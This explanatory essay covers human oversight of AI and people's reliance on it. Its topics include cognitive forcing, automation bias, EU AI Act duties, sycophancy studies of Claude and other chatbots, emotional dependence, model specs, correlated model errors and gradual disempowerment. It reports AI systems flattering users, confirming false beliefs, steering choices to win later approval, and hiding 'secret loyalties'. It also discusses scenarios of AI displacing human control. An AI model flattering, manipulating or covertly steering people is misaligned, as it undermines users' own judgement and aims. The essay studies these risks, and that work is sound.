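Another remedy makes people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs, which they call "cognitive forcing", with 199 people. One showed the AI's suggestion only after the person had made an initial decision, another showed it only on request, and the third made people wait for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI simply gave its suggestion with an explanation.

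But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that wants customers to like its product has a reason to avoid them. The designs also gave less help to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, including some of those who need it most.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them stick to it, which protects people from bad advice but also makes them more likely to reject good advice.

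Whether answering first helps depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it raises the share of the AI's errors that Priya corrects from 30% to 50%, and the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules from 1% to 4%. Their joint accuracy then rises by 1.6 percentage points if the AI is 80% accurate, but falls by almost 2 points if it is 95% accurate. An office that has staff answer first when using a weak AI might need to stop after upgrading to a more accurate one, unless it also wants Priya to keep practising.

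### Feedback and drills

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay and feedback improved both rates. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overruled 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed 92.2% of its right ones, compared with 20.0% and 87.6% among people without pay or feedback. By the formula, the paid group could have improved on an AI that was up to about 84% accurate, and the other group on one that was up to about 62% accurate.

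The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which mattered. Immediate feedback is also hard to provide at work. Priya may not learn that she wrongly refused a claim until the claimant wins an appeal a year later, and if the claimant doesn't appeal, she may never find out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. A drill could provide quick feedback. The benefits office could add old claims with known answers to Priya's caseload, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and tell her afterwards which errors she had missed. To measure both of her rates, the office would also have to include correct recommendations and count how many she rejected.

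Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone deliberately made it fail more often, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters did better with an imperfect AI. The office could avoid some of the loss of trust by telling Priya that drills happen and how accurate the AI is on real claims. But a drill with many more errors than her normal work would still make her suspicious for the wrong reason, and could overstate how many errors she catches on an ordinary day.

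### Reasons to keep a human decision

If the AI were 99% accurate and Priya's changes made its decisions less accurate overall, accuracy alone would favour removing her. But the formula counts every error equally. Refusing money to a disabled person who qualifies might be five times as bad as paying someone who doesn't. In that case, if all her corrections reversed wrongful refusals and all her mistakes were wrongful payments, she could wrongly reverse up to 2.5% of the AI's right answers, instead of 0.5%, before doing more harm than good.

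An AI's accuracy can also change. If Parliament altered the rules for disability benefit, an AI that had been right 99% of the time might be right only 60% until somebody updated it. Priya could then wrongly overrule up to a third of its right answers and still help, provided she corrected half of its errors. But after years of approving almost everything, she might be slow to notice the change. The office would need another way to detect it, such as a regular check of randomly chosen claims.

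Claimants may also want someone who can listen to them, explain a refusal and answer for it. A person can do this only if they have the time and authority to overrule the AI. If Priya has 40 seconds for each claim, she makes the AI's decisions look like human judgement and takes the blame for its mistakes.

Some questions have no agreed right answer, so nobody can calculate *a*, *d* or *f* for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied advice on such questions in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, for example whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then offered each person three AI advisers. The first recommended the decision that matched the person's values and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision for reasons the person cared about less. The third gave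 reasons based on the person's values but recommended the opposite decision.

People chose the adviser that shared their reasons but opposed their decision 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people don't only want an AI that agrees with them. But when advisers recommended the decision people favored, their reasons made no detectable difference. People chose the one whose reasons matched their own 31% of the time and the other 29%. A person who ignores bad reasons because she likes the conclusion has little warning that the same adviser may mislead her in the next case.

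The study doesn't show whether people catch bad advice, because it measured only which adviser they chose. Park and colleagues also inferred the matching decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the other option. Their clearest result is that people refused all three advisers more often when the AI would act for them (38% of the time) than when it would only give advice (12%). The six tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, were the same in both cases.

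### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, so the article would cover an AI like Priya's. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
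- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

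Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them catches half of the false matches and wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones. If their errors are independent, a quarter of the false matches get past both of them, instead of half with one checker, while about 4% of true matches are lost. The second check is worthwhile if acting against the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. It is less worthwhile if the second checker can see the first one's decision and simply agrees.

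For other systems, the article gives overseers the means to overrule the AI but doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. It also requires them to remain aware of automation bias, but this is a weaker remedy than the ones researchers have tested. Priya could know all about automation bias and still approve a wrong refusal, because nothing about that claim looked unusual.

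## Can people keep their own aims while relying on an AI?

Priya can check an AI's recommendation against the benefit rules, but no comparable rules exist for what a person should want. Researchers who study whether people's aims are their own therefore have to look for indirect signs.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest search for such signs, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product.

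Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly convince him that the land is scrub. It might get the facts right but press him, without his noticing, to put economic needs above the wildlife he cares about. Or it might draft a public comment for him that misstates his view. By "values" they mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations. They count neither deferring to an AI nor losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, as disempowerment by itself.

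A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, on a scale from none to severe. For value judgements, the potential is mild if a user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion, moderate if she regularly asks it whether she is a good person, and severe if she trusts only its ethical guidance. An AI model rated the conversations. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user's regret over sending a message the AI had written.

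| What the AI might distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None detected |
| Actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

Severe cases are rare, though 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million. Milder cases are much more common when people discuss their private lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development.

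These figures could be too low or too high. Sharma and colleagues call their counts of actual distortion a probable lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot. But when a problem is this rare, even a few false alarms can inflate the count. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the conversations counted as severe belief distortion. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that isn't precise enough to rule out such an error rate.

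The study also lacks a comparison group. A man who tells Claude that his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years, and a friend might have agreed with him too. The conversations show that Claude went along with such beliefs, but they can't show how much it strengthened them.

### What users thought of these conversations

Most often, Claude agreed with a false belief the user already suspected was true, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user then built on the answer. Sharma and colleagues call this sycophantic validation. Claude seldom invented the false beliefs itself. In conversations about values, users asked Claude to judge their partners and relatives, and it called the partner or relative toxic or narcissistic after hearing one side. In conversations about actions, it wrote whole romantic exchanges for users and told them how many hours to wait before replying.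 Users rarely objected to these responses.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion also got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. People may simply approve when they get the answer they asked for, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that some may really want to defer. But developers who train their models on such ratings could end up rewarding distortion. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers during training. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

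Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Both the models and the people who rate conversations may have changed.

People who had sent the AI's messages to partners or relatives often regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had come to believe a conspiracy theory went on believing it, even after ending relationships or losing money because of it. Regret can therefore be more useful for identifying actions that came from the AI than beliefs that did.

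### Loneliness and emotional dependence

Sharma and colleagues found more signs of actual distortion in conversations where users were strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. Attachment might make people easier to influence, for instance because they want to please the AI. Distress might also explain the link, since people in distress may be more likely both to become attached and to make decisions they regret.

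Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial that could have separated some of these explanations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

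People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever condition they were in. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to spend on it. Lonely people may therefore have talked to it more because they were lonely, so the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely. It also can't show what would have happened without a chatbot, because every group had one. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by capping it for half the participants.

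Severe dependence seems to affect a small share of users. According to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users send messages that suggest heightened emotional attachment to it, and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, those shares come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. But some people would have psychosis or mania whether or not they used a chatbot, so the second figure is not a count of people ChatGPT has harmed. These shares of users also can't be compared directly with the rates for Claude, which are shares of conversations, because one person can have dozens of conversations in a week.

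When OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, and some were attached to it. Fortune (2026) quotes one who had written that other models only say "I love you", while GPT-4o "made me feel it". Such a person is vulnerable because she depends on a company's decisions for comfort, but she may still choose her own job, friends and politics. Emotional dependence threatens her aims only if it also changes what she wants or makes her afraid to pursue it.

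### What flattering advice does to people

Experiments on sycophancy offer better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled how the AI behaved. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

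In the first of two experiments, 804 people read about a quarrel and imagined being the person at fault. Some then saw an AI's reply that took their side, while others saw one that agreed with the Reddit voters. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't.

| Difference made by the sycophantic AI (7-point scales) | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
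|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| How willing they were to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effect on people's own conflicts was smaller, as one would expect when they know the other person and have already partly made up their minds. It was still notable after one conversation, and it didn't depend much on personality or attitudes to AI. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason people became less willing to apologise.

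Both experiments compared one AI with another, so a critical AI could account for part of the gap by making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions straight afterwards, and people often don't act on an intention to apologise. It also isn't obvious which AI served people's own aims. If a woman has spent ten years apologising to a brother who insults her, an AI that tells her she did nothing wrong may bring her closer to what she values.

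Participants did not reliably correct for the flattery. They rated the sycophantic AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This agrees with the thumbs-up ratings for Claude, but here the researchers changed the AI's behaviour themselves, which shows that the flattery caused the higher ratings.

Real conversations may contain less sycophancy than these tests suggest. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic post that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic used its own automatic classifier and counted all such conversations. The Reddit posts, by contrast, were chosen because the writer was in the wrong. Both sets of figures suggest an AI is most likely to flatter people on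 questions where nobody can look up the answer.

### When the advice changes the judge

If a user's approval on the day is a poor guide, a guardian could aim at what the user will endorse later, as Forethought's guardian angel is meant to do. This works well for an angry email that Ines would regret by morning. It becomes circular when the advice itself affects what she later wants, because the advice then helps produce the endorsement that is supposed to justify it.

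Suppose only her career and being near her friends matter to Ines as she considers her job offer in another city. The new job scores 9 out of 10 for career and 3 for friends, while staying scores 4 and 8. Today she gives her career 40% of the weight and her friends 60%, so the new job scores 5.4 overall and staying scores 6.4.

Her AI could recommend either choice and then talk to her about it every day for a year. If it recommends the job, it will probably ask about her projects and congratulate her on each success, and she may come to care more about her career. If it recommends staying, it may ask about her friends instead.

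| When Ines judges the choice | Weight on career / friends | New job | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% / 60% | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| A year after advice to go | 70% / 30% | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| A year after advice to stay | 30% / 70% | 4.8 | 6.8 |

Ines will look back and call the advice good whichever advice she gets, so the guardian can't tell from her endorsement which advice was better. Worse, a guardian designed to maximize her later score would advise her to move to the new city, because 7.2 is more than 6.8, even though she now prefers to stay. This could happen without any lying or intent to manipulate her if the guardian learned from its users' later ratings and found that people who take ambitious jobs tend to rate it highly.

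The AI may not have caused the change in her weights, and the change may not be bad. Moving to a new city changes people, and so does a friend's encouragement. But her later approval looks the same whether she learned something about herself or absorbed the AI's enthusiasm.

### Ways out of the circle

One answer is to trust the earlier self. Ines could write down her priorities before she starts talking to the AI, and judge its advice by them a year later. The advice to go was a mistake by that standard. This protects her from drift, but it also treats everything she has learned as drift. If she sees her old friends as often as before and enjoys her work far more, the priorities she wrote down shouldn't bind her. Yudkowsky's Last Judge could likewise mistake moral progress for drift.

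The AI could instead show her a log of every time it praised her ambition, and she could ask herself whether she still stands by her new priorities. If the log makes her feel used, her later endorsement was worth little. But if she is grateful, that may be because the year has already changed the standards she judges it by. The test can expose some unwelcome influence, but passing it doesn't prove that there was none.

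A friend who had never used the AI would judge by standards it hadn't altered. He might notice that Ines used to talk about people and now talks about promotions. The Reddit voters gave a similar outside view of the quarrels, and often disagreed with the chatbots. But a friend may want her to stay for his own sake, and he mostly hears her version of events. A friend may also have consulted the same chatbot. Ines would do better to ask several people from different parts of her life, both before and after she decides.

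Or she could stop using the AI for a while. Most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments wore off within a year, so some of the influence on Ines might fade too. A break would help most before she accepts the job. After a year in the new city, she will have a lease, new colleagues and perhaps a partner, and a month without the AI won't change that. A break is hardest for the people most attached to their AI.

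Developers could also run a trial, which no single user can do. When two choices are close to a toss-up, they could, with users' consent, give half of them a case for one choice and half a case for the other, and later ask whether they are glad. If both groups are equally glad, users' endorsement is not evidence that the advice was good. The trial would test the guardian as a whole, but it wouldn't show what Ines should have done.

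The guardian could also give only advice that Ines would endorse however it had influenced her. She would be glad not to have sent her passwords to a scammer whether she cared more about her career or her friends, so the guardian can firmly warn her. Her verdict on the job depends on what the guardian says, so it should give her the facts without a recommendation. This rule seems the most promising answer, because a guardian following it could act in the clearest cases and would know when to hold back. But the guardian would have to predict its own influence, and somebody else would have to check those predictions.

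### Company rules on autonomy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, forbids the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by manipulating them or leaving out relevant facts. OpenAI also commits in the document not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy.

Its examples are more specific. When a user wonders whether a relationship is over, the assistant should help them think about when their feelings began to change rather than tell them to move on. When a user feels lonely, it should be warm without saying that it wishes it could hold them. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

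The ban on the assistant having its own agenda doesn't stop others from giving it one. For example, a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can tell the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that users may not know about the instruction. OpenAI has rules against some kinds of deception and doesn't allow such instructions to bias ChatGPT itself. But a user of another company's app could still follow an agenda she would reject if she knew whose it was.

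OpenAI also rejects a model that decides for itself what would be good for people. In a 2026 explanation of the document, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models should follow instructions within a set order of authority, with OpenAI's rules at the top. This rules out something like Goertzel's Nanny, but it makes users' autonomy depend on the people who write those rules.

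Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have. They describe the document as crucial to Claude's training. Anthropic concedes that Claude's answers might not always live up to it, and OpenAI admits something similar about its own models.

### Measuring support for human agency

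Outsiders can check whether models follow such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a system that turns the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, collects answers from 16 models and has other models judge whether the answers comply. The method can show that a company's model breaks the company's own rules, but not whether following those rules would protect anyone.

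*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) bases its tests on theories of human agency instead of company documents. It uses language models to simulate users and grade assistants' replies on six behaviours. The assistants gave low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, the behaviour most closely related to whether people keep their own aims. More capable models weren't consistently better, so developers can't count on greater capability to bring more support for agency.

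These results are a year old, and newer models may score differently. The larger limitation is that the test users are simulated and have no aims to lose. The benchmark can therefore show that a reply looks manipulative, but not that it would change what a real person wants. The benchmark would be more convincing if people who used high-scoring assistants for months kept their aims better than people who used low-scoring ones.

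### China's rules on human-like AI

China went further than voluntary documents in April 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. According to Just Security, the rules cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that sustain an emotional interaction with the user. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency among the risks the authorities had in mind.

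Providers must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis, limit excessive use and give users control over their data, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). They must also make it easy to leave, a duty that Digital Policy Alert traces to Article 19. That could help someone who wants to stop using an AI companion that keeps pleading with her to stay. But a provider can't detect distress without monitoring what people say in their most private conversations.

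The rules exempt services for work, education, research and customer support. This makes sense if the danger is attachment, but people can also let an AI shape their aims without being attached to it. An assistant that Ines uses only for work could still steer her towards a career she wouldn't otherwise have chosen, and a limit on excessive use wouldn't prevent this if she used it for only ten minutes a day.

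### What has been shown to work

Changing how an AI is trained can change how it treats people, for better or worse. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, then withdrew it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company has since trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment. Some former GPT-4o users complained to the press and online that the newer models felt different, partly because of the added guardrails. Their complaints suggest the models' behaviour changed, but not that the users became less dependent. Some may have moved to a companion app with fewer limits.

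Cheng and colleagues provide the only experimental evidence here that changing an AI's behaviour changes people's judgement. Their results support making models less sycophantic, whether a company does so because of a document or a law. Nobody has shown that the constitution, the Model Spec or the benchmarks help users keep their own aims. China's rules are too recent for anyone to know their long-term effect.

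Anthropic is well placed to test its constitution. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from a month before it came out, so the company could repeat their analysis on later ones. A fall in the rates wouldn't prove that the constitution caused it, because Anthropic has released new models since then and its users may have changed. The company could get a clearer answer by training a version of Claude to leave personal decisions to users, randomly giving it to some who consent, and asking them and people who know them a year later what had changed.

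## What happens when a whole society depends on the same systems?

Even a year-long trial of that kind would compare one group of users with another, so it could miss harms that appear only when nearly everyone relies on the same AI. Those harms can appear even if each person seems to get good advice.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose a town asks three engineers whether a bridge is safe, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three pass on the answer of one AI that is also right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 90% of the time.

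The town also loses disagreement as a warning sign. Three engineers working independently disagree on about 27% of bridges, which gives the town a reason to look again, and all three are wrong about only one bridge in 1,000. If they all repeat one AI's answer, they never disagree, and all three are wrong about one bridge in ten.

Real engineers would probably fall somewhere in between. If they repeated the AI's answer for half the bridges and judged the others independently, the majority would be right 93.6% of the time. An AI that was right 98% of the time would still be right more often than the majority of three independent engineers. But if it misjudged one type of bolt, it would make the same mistake on every bridge with that bolt, in every town that used the AI.

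Using different products may not restore the lost independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites an argument by Bommasani and colleagues that all products built on one underlying model can inherit its biases. Even separately built models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Switching to a rival may therefore offer less protection as models improve.

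Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline for comparison and on which models and questions are included. This matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters less to the town, which gets the same wrong answer from all three engineers whatever the cause.

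Shared judgement can also shut the same people out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with 0.3% if every firm had chosen at random. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since 20 firms with perfect judgement would all interview the same quarter and turn down the other 75%. The harm falls on good applicants whom the models underrate, because they can't find a firm that rates them higher. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring method can look best to each firm and still leave society worse off than less consistent, independent evaluators would.

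### Do people start to write and think alike?

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies from 2024 that found less variety when AI was involved. In the first, each human-written essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each essay by GPT-4. In the second, stories that people wrote with AI help were rated more creative but resembled one another more. In the third, ideas that people generated with ChatGPT also resembled one another more.

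The essay result is weak evidence about people who write with AI help, because it compares people's essays with essays an AI wrote alone. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) makes the same criticism of most of the studies it reviews. The other two results are more relevant because they come from people writing or brainstorming with an AI.

AI seems to threaten variety less when it edits people's writing than when it suggests what to say. In an experiment reported in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people who received ideas from an AI produced the most uniform collection of metaphors. When people came up with their own ideas and the AI only polished the wording, the collection kept its variety.

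*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research in which AI writing help steered people towards views favoured in the model's output. None of these experiments measured the opinions of a whole population that consulted an AI guardian every day.

More agreement can also help. If everyone on Mill Lane stopped believing Tom's story about the ambulances, the street would make a better decision. Agreement is more dangerous when the shared opinion is wrong, because there are fewer people left who might notice the mistake.

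### How institutions could stop needing people

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work those institutions depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people's work. If institutions no longer needed that work, they could gradually stop doing what people want, even if no AI disobeyed orders or tried to seize power.

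About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies produce what people want largely because people earn money and spend it. If AI did most work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and people would have less influence over what companies make. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster ones. People might still live comfortably on investments or state payments while an ever smaller share of the economy served them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

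Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only through them. Ideas that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. An AI that writes, selects and passes on material would weaken this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later models' training data, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

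States need people to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator depends on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems generated the revenue and did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens with fewer consequences. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to answer to taxpayers. The comparison is suggestive, but the outcome isn't inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its workers and needs them.

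Losses in one area can worsen losses in others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income to replace lost wages. That solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on the state for income just as the state stops relying on them for revenue. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep regulation weak, as tobacco companies did for decades.

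Personal guardians could add to the drift. Sharma and colleagues point out that people whose values an AI has distorted might still outcompete people who work without one, because they work faster. A growing share of important work could then reflect values that people would not have chosen on their own.

### Would everyone lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a forum, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AIs own nothing, the income they generate goes to the people who own them. Those owners can pay for the culture they want, and the leaders of governments and AI companies can ask honest AI advisers whether they are about to lose control. On this view, power would be concentrated in a few hands. The notes offer a rough guess that, if AIs reliably do what people intend, all humans losing power is about ten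 times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

A reply from the *Gradual Disempowerment* side argues that wealth and office protect people less than this suggests. Property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Buyers can't fully control culture, because culture shapes what they want to buy. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in how it collects taxes or how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI built to serve a ministry might put the ministry's interests above the minister's.

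As another forum user points out, however, English kings noticed when they lost their power. Charles I was executed, and James II was deposed. Jedlička (2026) makes a more general criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protest, conflict and organised resistance. A change in how people interpret AI could be enough to redirect events, just as customers' belief that a sound bank is failing can make it fail.

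Resistance is a good reason to doubt that the drift would be smooth, but it would work best while institutions still needed people. A strike has little force when AI can do the strikers' work, and an AI-run police force might stop a protest before it began. This also weakens another suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people can wait and deal with problems as they emerge. A slow process gives people time to learn, but that only helps if they still have the power to act.

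Ordinary politics might preserve that power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute the wealth it creates. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) counters that if an AI doesn't care about people, institutions can protect them only while the AI needs them or would lose a lot in a conflict with them. This objection depends on the AI not caring about people, because one that did might respect their institutions without needing them.

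Some people doubt that a relative decline in human influence would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett observes that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that people don't generally regret it. But the aristocracy lost influence to other people, and its members could still take part in the new society. If AI systems gained the influence and did nothing worthwhile with it, nobody would benefit in the same way.

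The first part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the most convincing, since people usually have more influence when they can withhold something valuable. The claim that all of humanity would permanently lose control requires much more to go wrong. Less would have to go wrong for power to become concentrated. Even without mass unemployment, a widely used guardian would give its controllers unusual influence.

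### Who would control the guardian?

A guardian that perfectly follows its controllers' wishes makes this problem worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people could dominate everyone else if they had a near-monopoly on extremely powerful AI that did what they wanted. Much weaker systems could have a large effect too. If a guardian advised 40 million voters and persuaded one in 200 to switch parties, it would move 200,000 votes. Users might not notice, since each would see only a few pieces of ordinary advice. Parisi and colleagues' AI facilitators shifted some charity allocations by several percentage points without reducing participants' trust in the process.

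| Who runs the guardian | How they could misuse it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Favour the ruling party, or report its critics | Elections, courts and a free press |
| A company | Favour its owners, advertisers or business partners | Regulators, lawsuits and customers who leave |
| Anyone, using an open model | Retrain a copy to manipulate its users | Outside testing, and the freedom to switch to another copy |
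| The user, on her own machine | Use it to harm other people, or accept a biased model without knowing | Laws against the harm, and her control over updates and data |

A state has the most power to compel people to use its guardian, although voters can in principle remove the people in charge. A company usually can't compel anyone, but leaving becomes difficult if employers and public services all require its product. Anybody can download and change an open model, and its developer can't take it back. This protects users from a sudden shutdown but also makes a dangerous version impossible to recall.

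Owning a guardian gives a user the most direct control over its settings, but few people could train a capable model from scratch. So a million privately owned guardians could start from the same model and share any bias its developer built into it. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends developing ways to inspect AI systems for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden instructions to serve someone other than their stated users. Users would need these inspections even for models they had downloaded.

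*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that neither concentrated nor widely spread control is automatically safe. It also says that concentration alone doesn't prove people would lose power permanently, and that anyone who predicts this must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. With a widely used guardian, those means could fail because the voters, judges and journalists who would have to correct its controllers might all be taking its advice.

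Giving those groups separate systems would help. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar supports ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI. A parliament could then examine a minister's plans without relying on the minister's system. But if one company supplied both systems, it could still influence both sides.

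### Losing the way back

A society can discover that it depends on a system when the system stops. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Technicians knew how to repair the computers, so most were working again within about a week, and the staff who used them still knew how to do their jobs.

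The accountants who had forgotten routine tasks after a decade of automation would have had a more serious problem if every firm had automated the same tasks, since nobody would have been left to teach them. When a whole profession loses a skill, firms can't simply hire people who still have it.

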